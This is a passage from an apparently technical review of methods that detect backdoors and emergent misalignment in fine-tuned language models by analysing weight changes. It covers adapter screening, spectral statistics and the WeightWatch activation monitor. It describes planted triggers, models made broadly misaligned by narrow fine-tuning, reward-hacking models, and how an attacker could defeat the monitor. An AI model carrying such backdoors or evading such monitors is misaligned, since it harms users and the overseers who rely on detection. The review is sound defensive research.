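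Adapters are an easier case by the programme's standards, because NIST trained networks from scratch where it could, partly to make detection harder. When all the models come from one base, a detector can ignore everything that fine-tuning left unchanged, which Reese and colleagues say makes the problem much easier. This may be why PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT did so well on 7-billion-parameter models when the attack was familiar.

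### What the location of a statistic adds

A common base also determines whether it helps to know where in a network a weight or statistic comes from. Networks trained from different random starts have no shared order of neurons, so the tenth neuron in one may have the same function as the fiftieth in another. For the linear classifier, the weights in each matrix were therefore sorted by size, which removes the arbitrary order but also any information about a weight's position in the matrix. For networks trained from random starts, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on a digit classifier and from 0.44 to 0.90 on a traffic-sign classifier. For two types of image model from a round that mostly used pre-trained starting points, sorting lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 and from 0.98 to 0.81.

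Z-PEFT's design suits the second situation. Adapters for the same base model share its heads, so a statistic for the fifth head of layer 20 describes the same component in every adapter. Global summaries lose this per-head information, and using it probably contributes to Z-PEFT's success.

But knowing where a weight change is concentrated is not enough to know what it does. Flipping the sign of every weight change in an adapter leaves all 49,152 of Z-PEFT's statistics unchanged, so Z-PEFT could not tell a change that teaches toxicity from the reversed change that suppresses it.

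Explanations of the classifier's decisions have the same limit. In a logistic regression, a statistic's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. For one correctly flagged AdaLoRA adapter, stable rank contributed most, multiplying the odds of a backdoor by about 126. For RIPPLES, concentration and kurtosis contributed most. In two LoRA adapters of rank 1,024, one clean and one backdoored, stable rank, effective rank and entropy moved the scores in opposite directions. An auditor can learn from these explanations which statistics were unusual, but not what the trigger is or how the model responds to it. Pitzalis and colleagues add that the contributions describe the classifier and do not show that a backdoor causes the spectral differences.

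Reese and colleagues likewise distinguish weight analysis in general, which gives a probability that a model has a backdoor, from trigger inversion, which can produce the trigger itself. Even finding a trigger does not prove malice. The programme found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that a model acquires from ordinary data, for instance by associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Attackers can exploit some of these just like planted backdoors.

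### Screening a repository: a hypothetical example

Suppose a public repository has 100,000 adapters and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. Suppose also that a detector finds 95 per cent of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean ones.

| | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters in the repository | 100 | 99,900 |
| Adapters flagged | 95 | 4,995 |

Of the 5,090 flagged adapters, 95 (just under 2 per cent) have a backdoor. The flag is still informative, since it raises the odds of a backdoor 19-fold (95/5), but only from 1:999 to 19:999.

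The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1 per cent for half of the flagged adapters to be backdoored. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector's rate is that low, its developers would have to test it on more than 3,000 clean adapters similar to those in the repository without a single false alarm.

The example also favours the detector. On the held-out Alpaca attack, Z-PEFT's accuracy was 64 per cent. If half of those test adapters were backdoored, it found 64 per cent of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 36 per cent of the clean ones. At those rates, fewer than 2 in every 1,000 flagged adapters in the repository would have a backdoor.

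A second test can raise the odds much further if its errors are independent of the first test's. With the original rates, such a test of the same quality would flag about 340 of the 5,090 adapters flagged by the first, and 90 of those would be backdoored. A second statistic from the same weights is unlikely to be independent, because an unusual but harmless training recipe could easily affect both. Reese and colleagues suggest combining a quick weight screen with trigger inversion, which takes more computation. In this example, the screen would reduce the number of adapters that need trigger inversion from 100,000 to 5,090, but would miss five backdoors.

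## The weight changes of emergently misaligned models

A backdoored model misbehaves only when its trigger appears, and its developer chose the bad response in advance. Emergent misalignment is closer to what safety researchers fear, because the bad behaviour appears in ordinary conversations and goes far beyond anything in the training data. If misaligned training changes the weights in a recognisable way, emergently misaligned models should be a good place to look for that change.

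### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and none of the answers mentioned the flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it did so in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions and in 6 per cent on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course, so the model seems to have learned from the apparent intent of the code.

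A judge, usually another language model, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold is there to exclude nonsense.

The rate of misaligned answers varies greatly between models. Nadaf found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the supposedly harmless educational version. Using the educational version as the benign control for this model would therefore mean comparing two misaligned models.

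In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) used better-matched pairs of datasets. One pair contains insecure and secure code written for the same requests, and the other contains bad and good medical advice. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on these datasets, either with adapters or by full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. After training on insecure code, the instruct model gave 3.4 per cent misaligned answers with a rank-32 adapter but only 0.3 per cent with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice had a much larger effect, producing 22 per cent misaligned answers, compared with 1 per cent for good advice. Whether a dataset misaligns a model therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

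### What a rank-one adapter shows

In 2025, Turner and colleagues showed that a single rank-1 adapter can make a model broadly misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt found the most misalignment at the lowest rank. When they trained a model on insecure code, 10.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned at rank 1, 7.4 per cent at rank 8, 5.1 per cent at rank 32 and 1.3 per cent at rank 64. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model did not show this pattern.

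Gupta's argument for detecting misalignment by its spikes relies on the rank-1 result, which shows that a rank-1 weight change can cause misalignment, but not that benign training needs a higher rank. Any rank-1 change has only one non-zero singular value, so its stable rank is exactly 1 and its leading direction accounts for the whole change. The same is true of a rank-1 adapter trained on secure code, so the likelihood ratio for these statistics is 1.

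Full fine-tuning is a better test because it doesn't limit the rank of the weight change. Drake and Eberstadt took the weight change from full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, kept only its R strongest directions and measured the model's misalignment again. As they raised R to a maximum of 256, the misalignment rate rose steadily and then levelled off near the rate with the full weight change. They describe this misalignment as "distributed and high-rank". They tested only one training run, but the result is direct evidence against the assumption that misaligned training concentrates its effect in a few directions.

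The result does not rule out a spike, because a weight change can have a few strong directions above hundreds of weaker ones that also matter. But Altaf found the same shape in benign fine-tuning, so a spike of this kind would not distinguish a misaligned model from a benign one.

Training methods also affect rank when the task is harmless. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) compares methods for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, using a model with about 8 billion parameters. Ordinary LoRA at low ranks produced weight changes with a low effective rank. Two more structured adapters, DoRA and QuanTA, produced a higher effective rank than full fine-tuning, although they trained less than 0.6 per cent of the parameters. A low effective rank might therefore reflect the developer's choice of adapter rather than misalignment.

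The size of the weight change explains misalignment no better. Drake and Eberstadt repeated full fine-tuning on insecure code with increasing penalties on the distance from the original weights. The strongest penalty reduced the share of insecure code from 9.9 per cent to zero, but broad misalignment stayed between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent at every penalty strength. This shows only that shrinking the change does not create misalignment. A penalty might still reduce misalignment in a model that would be misaligned without it.

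### Directions shared by misaligned models

Even if misaligned changes have no distinctive rank, they might point in similar directions. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models misaligned by different datasets converge on a similar direction in their activations. Nadaf tested this on three published adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice. After removing the component common to all the shifts, Nadaf calculated a sharing index, which measures how much the adapters move the model's activations in the same direction. The three adapters scored 0.90, against 0.11 for random adapters of the same size and shape.

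Drake and Eberstadt found much weaker agreement. The cosine between their misalignment directions was 0.27 for code and medical advice, 0.12 for medical and financial advice, and 0.04 for financial and sports advice. They had first rescaled the activations so that directions in which all activations vary widely did not dominate the comparison. Without this step, the cosine for financial and sports advice was 0.57. The studies used different models and training methods, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but the apparent convergence depends on how it is measured.

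The weight changes of emergently misaligned models also seem to overlap. In 2025, Arturi and colleagues reported that these models share parameter subspaces, where a subspace is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions. Nadaf built a subspace of eight weight directions from the published adapters and found that misaligned fine-tuning concentrated its change there roughly a hundredfold.

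However, a direction that controls misalignment in the activations may not be visible in the weight change that causes the misalignment, because later layers transform what earlier layers add. Suppose fine-tuning makes layer 10 add (1, 0) to its output, and later layers turn this into (0, 1) by layer 30. If (0, 1) at layer 30 makes the model give harmful answers, the change at layer 10 is the entire cause, but the vector it adds has a cosine of zero with the harmful direction.

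Nadaf found signs of such a gap. Nadaf located a "persona" subspace in the original model by comparing its activations on identical responses that followed an instruction describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, so it may have removed more than misalignment.

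When Nadaf instead prevented the weights from changing along the same subspace, 26.6 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7 per cent without the restriction. The comparison with the activation experiment is imperfect, because these runs trained only two types of weight matrix rather than seven. The result is still consistent with a direct measurement of a published adapter, in which only 0.3 per cent of the weight change's size lay along the persona subspace. Subtracting that part did not reduce misalignment. An auditor who searched a misaligned model's ΔW for a known activation direction could therefore find almost nothing.

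### Subspaces shared by benign fine-tunes

A subspace shared by misaligned models is evidence of misalignment only if benign fine-tuning does not use it too. Benign weight changes also overlap. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) analysed 500 Mistral-7B adapters trained on different tasks and found that 16 or fewer directions held most of the information in every layer. *EigenLoRAx* (2025) reports that adapters share their main directions across task domains. Two misaligned adapters could therefore overlap simply because both are adapters for the same model.

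Altaf observed this in full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B by comparing the subspaces formed by the 16 strongest output directions of each run's weight changes. Identical subspaces would score 1, and random ones 0.02 to 0.04. Pairs of runs on the same kind of data scored 0.26 to 0.32, while pairs on different kinds, such as Wikipedia articles and Python code, scored 0.20 to 0.22. The data affected the directions, but much of the overlap remained when the data changed.

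Training on benign data also pulls a model towards misaligned answers. Nadaf compared the first training step with the direction that most quickly raises the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. The cosine between the two was 0.019 for insecure code and 0.023 for benign chat, against about 0.000003 for a random step. On identical code, the insecure version pulled only about 7 per cent harder than the educational version.

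Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a part of weight space devoted to safety in five Llama and Qwen models. They compared the weight changes from three kinds of training: the developer's alignment training, fine-tuning on 20,000 mathematics problems, and fine-tuning on 4,000 harmful answers. For each change, they kept the strongest output directions in a matrix Q, as columns of length 1 at right angles to one another. The overlap of two subspaces with k₁ and k₂ directions is

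overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Two ten-dimensional subspaces that share five directions and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.5. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, the overlap expected by chance would be 0.01.

The greatest overlap was between fine-tuning on mathematics and harmful fine-tuning. If the weights had a distinct region for safety, alignment training and harmful fine-tuning should have overlapped the most, because they change safety in opposite ways and the overlap ignores signs, so opposite changes count as identical. Mathematics and harmful fine-tuning may have overlapped more because both started from the same aligned model, whereas alignment training started from the base model. But this does not explain why, when Ponkshe and colleagues did the safety training themselves, it overlapped most with the mathematics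 training that followed it, not with the harmful training.

They also tried to remove the harmful part of a mixed weight change. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics data with 20 per cent harmful examples raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 74 to 81 per cent and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. Across the models tested, removing the part of the change along the main alignment directions reduced both increases. It lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, but didn't reduce harmfulness any faster.

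Given these results, it is unsafe to assume that a direction found in harmful fine-tuning is specific to harm. The results do not rule out a safety-specific subspace, however, because the datasets differed in size as well as content and the method considers only the strongest directions.

### Harmless data, harmful results

Benign data can weaken a model's safeguards, which further complicates comparing benign and misaligned fine-tuning. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had a judge score their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives some of the average scores.

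| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred mathematics problems increased Qwen's harmfulness nearly as much as fine-tuning on bad medical advice. It had much less effect on Llama, and none when training used LoRA, so Springer and colleagues overstate the result when they say that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. The test also measures only whether a model complies with harmful requests, which is narrower than emergent misalignment. A model that has lost its safeguards complies with such requests but may not volunteer harmful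 advice when asked an innocent question.

Springer and colleagues offer a theory of why unrelated training does this. Let Δθ be the change in all the weights, strung together as one vector. For small changes, the loss of aligned behaviour is approximately

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how quickly the model's answers shift as the weights move in each direction. F is large in only a few directions. A random change would almost entirely miss them. If a billion-weight model had 100 sensitive directions, only about one ten-millionth of the change's squared length would lie along them.

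But training does not move the weights in a random or constant direction. After a short training time t, the change is approximately

Δθ ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

where g is the initial gradient and H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Even if g has no component along the sensitive directions, Hg may have one. The movement along them then grows with t², and the damage, which depends on the square of that movement, grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

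The proof guarantees this damage only if Hg points towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues confirmed experimentally that F is concentrated in a few directions, but they did not measure the curvature term because doing so takes too much computation. The t⁴ law therefore explains how benign training could cause harm, but they have not shown that this mechanism caused the harm in the table.

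On this theory, the damage a weight change does depends on its direction relative to F, so two changes with identical singular values could do very different amounts of damage. Springer and colleagues therefore built an overlap score by putting a compressed version of the actual weight change into the formula. With full fine-tuning, the score was clearly higher for bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful answers than for the benign datasets. It did not clearly pick out 100 ordinary instructions chosen for their likely effect on safety, although fine-tuning on them raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness.

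Doubling a weight change quadruples this score, so part of the separation may reflect the amount of training. The score is also not a statistic of the weights alone, because estimating F requires examples of safe answers.

A general drift away from alignment training is also a poor indicator of emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt measured whether fine-tuning moved an instruct model's activations back towards those of its base model. They tested four models, trained on either secure or insecure code with one of two methods. In all four, the cosine between the change in activations and the direction from base to instruct was between −0.75 and −0.80, so they had moved back towards the base to a similar degree. But only the adapter trained on insecure code was noticeably misaligned.

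### The missing matched comparison

Benign weight changes often have strong leading directions, and the misalignment caused by full fine-tuning on bad medical advice needed many directions. The evidence so far is therefore against a simple split in which misaligned changes are concentrated and benign ones are diffuse. The two kinds could still differ in degree, but no published study appears to have compared their spectra using the same base model, the same training recipe and changes of the same size.

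The closest result comes from Drake and Eberstadt, who measured how much of each weight change lay along their misalignment direction, relative to a random change of the same size. For adapters on the instruct model, the ratio was 3.68 after training on insecure code and 1.71 after secure code. For full fine-tuning, the ratios were 1.43 and 1.45, but neither model was noticeably misaligned. The adapter result suggests that weights can carry a trace of misalignment beyond the size of the change. However, the trace is in the singular vectors, not the spectrum, and finding it required activations from models that had already misbehaved.

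In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) have already run the behavioural tests for a larger comparison. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control version of each model on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and random seed, which gives 96 matched pairs. They tested the models on 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and dangerous advice, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. Computing the spectra of these weight changes would take little extra work. However, the study used rank-32 adapters, so testing for a spike above a random bulk would require repeating the training with full fine-tuning.

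Models trained with identical settings can have weight changes of different sizes. A model that already gives good medical advice has little to learn from more of it, but training on bad advice forces it to change. Researchers could save copies of the models trained on good and bad advice throughout training, then compare them both after the same number of steps and when their weight changes are the same size. A difference that appeared only in the first comparison might merely reflect how much each model's weights had changed.

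If the misaligned changes were more concentrated in both comparisons, across several models and datasets, that would support Gupta's assumption, at least for that training recipe. The next step would be to train a control model on something equally new but harmless, such as answering every medical question in verse. If its weight changes were just as concentrated, the statistic would be detecting an unfamiliar habit rather than misalignment.

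If the two groups overlapped, the spectrum couldn't be used to tell them apart, and any remaining signal would have to come from the singular vectors. The benign changes could also be *more* concentrated, and Gupta's test would then tend to flag the wrong models. This is a real possibility, because Altaf's scrambled Wikipedia text produced the most concentrated change of all.

Testing models trained on one dataset would not be enough to answer the question. Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can behave badly in very different ways, so a spectral difference found in models trained on insecure code might not appear in models trained on bad medical advice.

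### The missing clean base

Even a clear result would apply first to models made, like these, by a short fine-tune on known data from a known starting point. A goal acquired during large-scale training might develop gradually, alongside the model's knowledge and skills. There might then be no earlier copy of the model with all the skills but not the goal, so the auditor could not isolate the goal by subtracting that copy's weights.

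Subtracting the base can also hide a change made late in training. Altaf measured how much the stages of training changed the weights of OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developers published intermediate versions. Supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by 9.8 per cent of their size, while preference training and reinforcement learning each changed them by less than half a per cent. The squared size of the reinforcement-learning change was therefore less than 0.3 per cent of the squared size of the fine-tuning change. If a hidden objective arose during reinforcement learning, an auditor with only the base and final models would have to find it in a difference that came almost entirely from ordinary fine-tuning.

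Having the intermediate version would help, but it might not be enough. About half of the stored weights did not change during the reinforcement-learning stage, and only 3 per cent of the directions in the measured change were stronger than any that rounding the weights could have produced.

An auditor who looks only at the spectrum of the weight difference may also subtract the wrong base without noticing. The main published version of the OLMo base turned out to be unrelated to the fine-tuned model. The cosine between their weights was 0.00, which exposed the mistake immediately. But the stable rank of the difference was 7.7 per cent of its maximum, close to the 8.0 per cent for the real fine-tuning change and far below the 33.6 per cent for noise.

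Emergent misalignment has also appeared in more realistic training. Domingues and colleagues cite 2025 work in which it arose during reinforcement learning in production, after models learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored. Examining those models' weights would better test whether an unplanned goal leaves a trace there, but the weight comparisons described here use models deliberately fine-tuned on narrow datasets.

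## Reading the singular vectors of a weight change

Drake and Eberstadt had misbehaving models to learn from. An auditor without such models has to guess the behaviour from the weight change, and the natural place to start is with the change's singular vectors.

The leading input vector v₁ shows which activations the weight change affects most, and the leading output vector u₁ shows what it adds to the layer's output. Each is a list of several thousand numbers that nobody can read directly, so an auditor has to look for tokens or activations that point in the same direction.

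A simplified case shows why these vectors should have anything to do with the training data. Suppose every training step feeds the layer the same activation a. If g₁ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output and η is the step size, the first step changes the matrix by −ηg₁aᵀ. After T steps,

ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)aᵀ

This matrix has one non-zero singular value, with its input vector along a and its output vector along the sum of the gradients. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) offers this argument only as an intuition, because real training mixes many activations. But a trigger that recurs in hundreds of examples may come fairly close to this rank-one case.

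The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because replacing u₁ and v₁ with −u₁ and −v₁ gives the same matrix. An auditor therefore has to interpret both each vector and its negative.

### How much the singular values leave out

Some questions can be answered without the singular vectors. *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) reports that Salama and colleagues predicted the size of an adapter's training set from its singular values alone. This fits Paul's finding that the size of a weight change reflects the amount of training. Classifiers based on spectral statistics also detected familiar backdoors about as well as classifiers based on raw weights.

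When Altaf kept a weight change's singular values but randomised its directions, the model lost almost all of the behaviour the change had produced.

Putterman and colleagues trained thousands of adapters for language models and image generators, then trained classifiers to predict facts about each adapter from its weights. The facts included which data sources a language model had learned from and whether the person in an image generator's training photographs had facial hair. The classifiers differed in what they received as input. For a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, the main options are:

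| Input to the classifier | Numbers per layer | Unaffected by the choice of factors | Distinguishes BA from −BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factors B and A | 131,072 | No | Yes |
| Singular values of BA | 16 | Yes | No |
| Every entry of BA | 16.8 million | Yes | Yes |
| A learned compression of BA (GL-net) | About 1,000 | Yes | Yes |

The third column matters because many pairs of factors describe the same adapter. For any invertible matrix R, (BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA, so two files can contain entirely different numbers and have the same effect. Singular values are the same for all such pairs, but they also stay the same when one factor is negated, which Putterman and colleagues point out can completely destroy the fine-tuned model's performance. GL-net removes the irrelevant variation and keeps the sign by shrinking each factor before multiplying the two together. It did well on most of the prediction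 tasks.

How much accuracy a classifier loses by using only the singular values therefore depends on what it has to predict. An adapter for a bearded face need not make a larger weight change, or one concentrated in fewer directions, than an adapter for a clean-shaven face, so the singular values may not distinguish them.

### Reading a direction as words

The most direct way to interpret an output vector is to turn it into words. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and a final matrix turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An auditor can multiply u₁ by the same matrix and list the highest-scoring tokens.

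Suppose that u₁ is (0.8, 0.6) and that the final matrix has the rows (1, 0.5) for "HACKED", (−0.2, 0.9) for "hello" and (0.5, −1) for "sorry". Multiplying the matrix by u₁ gives scores of 1.1, 0.38 and −0.2, so "HACKED" scores highest. Flipping the sign of u₁ also flips the signs of the scores, which puts "sorry" first.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried this on the Llama adapters from their backdoor study, some of which had learned to reply "HACKED" to a trigger. They took the leading output vector of the attention output matrix in layer 21, listed its 20 highest-scoring tokens, and recorded the position of the first one from the "HACK" family, or 21 if there was none.

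| Adapters | Average position of the first "HACK" token |
|---|---|
| Benign | 21.0 (never present) |
| 1 per cent of training data poisoned | 20.35 |
| 3 per cent poisoned | 9.59 |
| 5 per cent poisoned | 4.75 |

At 5 per cent poisoning, the planted response was often near the top of the list. This is much more informative than a high energy concentration, which would be the same whatever word the backdoor produced. In the weakest attacks, at 1 per cent poisoning, the response was usually unreadable.

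The test was also easier than an audit because the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to notice it among 20 tokens at each end of the direction, in every matrix and layer examined, without knowing that it mattered. The method suits backdoors that produce a fixed word, whereas a model that writes insecure code when it sees a trigger has no single word to find. A direction in an early layer may also look meaningless because later layers transform it before it affects the output.

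### Monitoring activations along the singular vectors

Zhong and Raghunathan compare the directions with activations instead of words. Their method, WeightWatch, needs the fine-tuned model, its base model and many ordinary conversations.

1. In each layer, subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights for the attention output matrix and the MLP's down matrix. These two matrices produce everything the layer adds to the residual stream.
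2. Take the 20 strongest output vectors of each difference, which gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on the ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine between it and the activation at any token.
4. Flag a new conversation if the cosine at any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction, with a small margin for numerical error.
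5. Widen the range to include the new value.

The method uses the singular values only to rank the directions. It needs no examples of bad behaviour, but somebody has to use the trigger while the monitor is running. Its last step may also cause it to miss the second use of the same trigger, so an operator has to act on the first flag.

The false-alarm rate has a simple upper limit. Suppose the monitor has seen n − 1 conversations and the next one comes from the same source. The new conversation is as likely as any other to have the highest value along a given direction, so the chance is 1/n, and the same is true of the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

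2t/n

For Llama-2-7b, the monitor skips the last three of 32 layers and follows 1,160 directions. After 45,000 conversations, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be about 5 per cent with one range per direction. WeightWatch keeps separate ranges for the user's words and the model's, which doubles the limit to about 10 per cent. The measured rates were below 1 per cent, probably because an unusual conversation tends to exceed several ranges at once. The limit does not hold if users start to talk about something new.

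### Backdoor detection

The backdoored models refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan tested published models, trained with adapters or with reinforcement learning on poisoned human feedback, and models they fully fine-tuned themselves. The full fine-tuning figures are averages over 15 saved copies, and the reinforcement learning figures are averages over five models.

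| Training | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| Adapter | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| Adapter | Any one of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Adapter | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| Adapter | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
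| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | One phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

These results are strong, but Zhong and Raghunathan's summary figure of 93 to 100 per cent of triggered answers flagged excludes the adapter with three alternative triggers. They attribute its lower rate to two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", being common in the ordinary conversations. When they trained a new adapter with rarer trigger words, the share flagged before the answer rose from 27 to 53 per cent, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67 to 70 per cent. Common trigger words therefore seem to explain little of the shortfall at the end of the answer. The new adapter was somewhat incoherent, which may have made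 its backdoor harder to detect.

Incoherence seems to have mattered in the full fine-tuning tests too. In an earlier version of the work, the method flagged only 56 per cent of answers for two words together and 73 per cent for either of two words. Zhong and Raghunathan then found that poor training data had made those models incoherent. They generated better data and retrained the models, and this retraining, rather than a better detector, improved the results.

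In the new training set, half of the 1,252 examples contained the trigger, so the backdoor was a large part of what the model learned and was likely to appear among the strongest directions. The reinforcement-learning models are a harder test because Zhong and Raghunathan subtracted the original Llama-2-7b, so the weight change also included the training that made it an assistant. The method still flagged nearly every trigger. In one of these models, a single direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. That direction was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an auditor who read only the leading vector would have missed it.

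The saved copies show that the monitor can detect a phrase from the training data before the phrase has its full effect on the model's behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan estimate that the backdoors in the fully fine-tuned models formed around step 250, but for the one-word and two-words-together triggers, the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. Lelle's statistic behaved similarly on the smaller Qwen model, and the benign-trigger control is missing here too.

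Even a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent would produce 5,000 false alarms in a million conversations. But unlike a suspicious score for an entire adapter, each flag gives a reviewer a particular prompt and direction to examine.

### Detecting erased topics

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge or abilities, a process called unlearning. The method should flag questions about the removed topic, since the fine-tuning changed how the model handles them.

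By the time each model finished answering, the method had flagged 91 per cent of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95 per cent of harmful requests in a model trained to scramble its internal activity on such requests. In Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget dangerous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36 per cent. It wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary conversations.

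Removing the flagged directions from Zephyr-RMU's activations restored some of the lost knowledge. Unlearning had lowered its score on a test of hazardous biology from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, and the score recovered to 56.2 per cent when the monitor used narrower ranges, which also raised false alarms to 8.5 per cent. In the Harry Potter model, the directions were connected to the topic, but removing them did not restore the facts. Before the intervention, the model placed the giant spider Aragog in a story called "Harry Huggins". Afterwards it named the Harry Potter series, but gave the author as R.L. Stine and the spider's home as the planet Hexaria.

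### Directions in OLMo, Qwen and Llama

An auditor can use the same directions without waiting for an alarm. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they gave another language model ten of the conversations with the highest cosines and ten of those with the lowest, and asked it to describe each group in at most ten words. They then counted the directions whose descriptions contained particular keywords:

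| Subject of the description | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Mathematics or formulas | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Emoji | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Politics | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Some of these differences matched the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50 per cent of its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. The count of directions correctly ranked Qwen first but did not reveal the gap between OLMo and Llama.

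OLMo's training data is public, so the method's findings could be checked against it. About one example in a thousand was a Midjourney prompt, which means the method had found a real and rather obscure part of the training data. But political content made up 1.7 to 3.7 per cent of the samples examined, and no direction's description mentioned it. Zhong and Raghunathan reply that data can be present without changing behaviour much, and they recommend testing behaviour as the main check. This is reasonable, but it means an auditor cannot treat a topic's absence from the descriptions as evidence that the model never trained on it.

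Most of the descriptions are also less clear than the table suggests. Many describe where the text breaks off, such as "Multilingual chats truncated on frequent short function or stem tokens". Even a random direction has some conversations at its extremes, and a language model asked to describe them will produce a description. An auditor would need to run the same procedure on random directions to know how many of the apparent topics are meaningful.

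The method can only find behaviours that occur in the conversations it processes. If none of the million conversations contains a backdoor's trigger, the auditor may examine the direction that corresponds to the backdoor and see only unrelated text.

### When the singular vectors are the wrong directions

WeightWatch assumes that each learned behaviour has its own singular vector. This can fail because singular vectors must be perpendicular, while the directions of different behaviours can be at any angle. Suppose fine-tuning adds two equally strong behaviours whose input directions are perpendicular but whose output directions, p and q, are 60 degrees apart. The leading output singular vector then lies halfway between p and q, and the second lies along their difference, so neither represents either behaviour. If p and q are perpendicular instead, the two singular values are equal, so any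 perpendicular pair of directions in the same plane is an equally valid choice of output singular vectors.

A network can also store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features then share directions, so a decomposition into perpendicular vectors cannot separate them all. Zhong and Raghunathan observed many directions that seemed to mix several functions. For one direction in Llama, two of the ten conversations at one extreme were about Chinese political doctrine, and the others covered programming, Japanese and the First World War. The ten-word description left out the politics and mentioned only that the text broke off in mid-sentence.

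WeightWatch also uses only output vectors, so it would select the same directions for a weight change and for its exact reverse. The two would have the same spectrum as well. An auditor could distinguish them by the pairing of u₁ with v₁, but only if the auditor could interpret both vectors.

The method also needs the right base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to the full weights without subtracting a base, detection ranged from perfect to nearly random depending on the model. They say the method is not robust against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could reorder the model's hidden dimensions, so that subtracting the base would compare unrelated weights. An auditor could notice this trick because the difference would be far too large for a fine-tune.

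### Training a model to describe its own weight change

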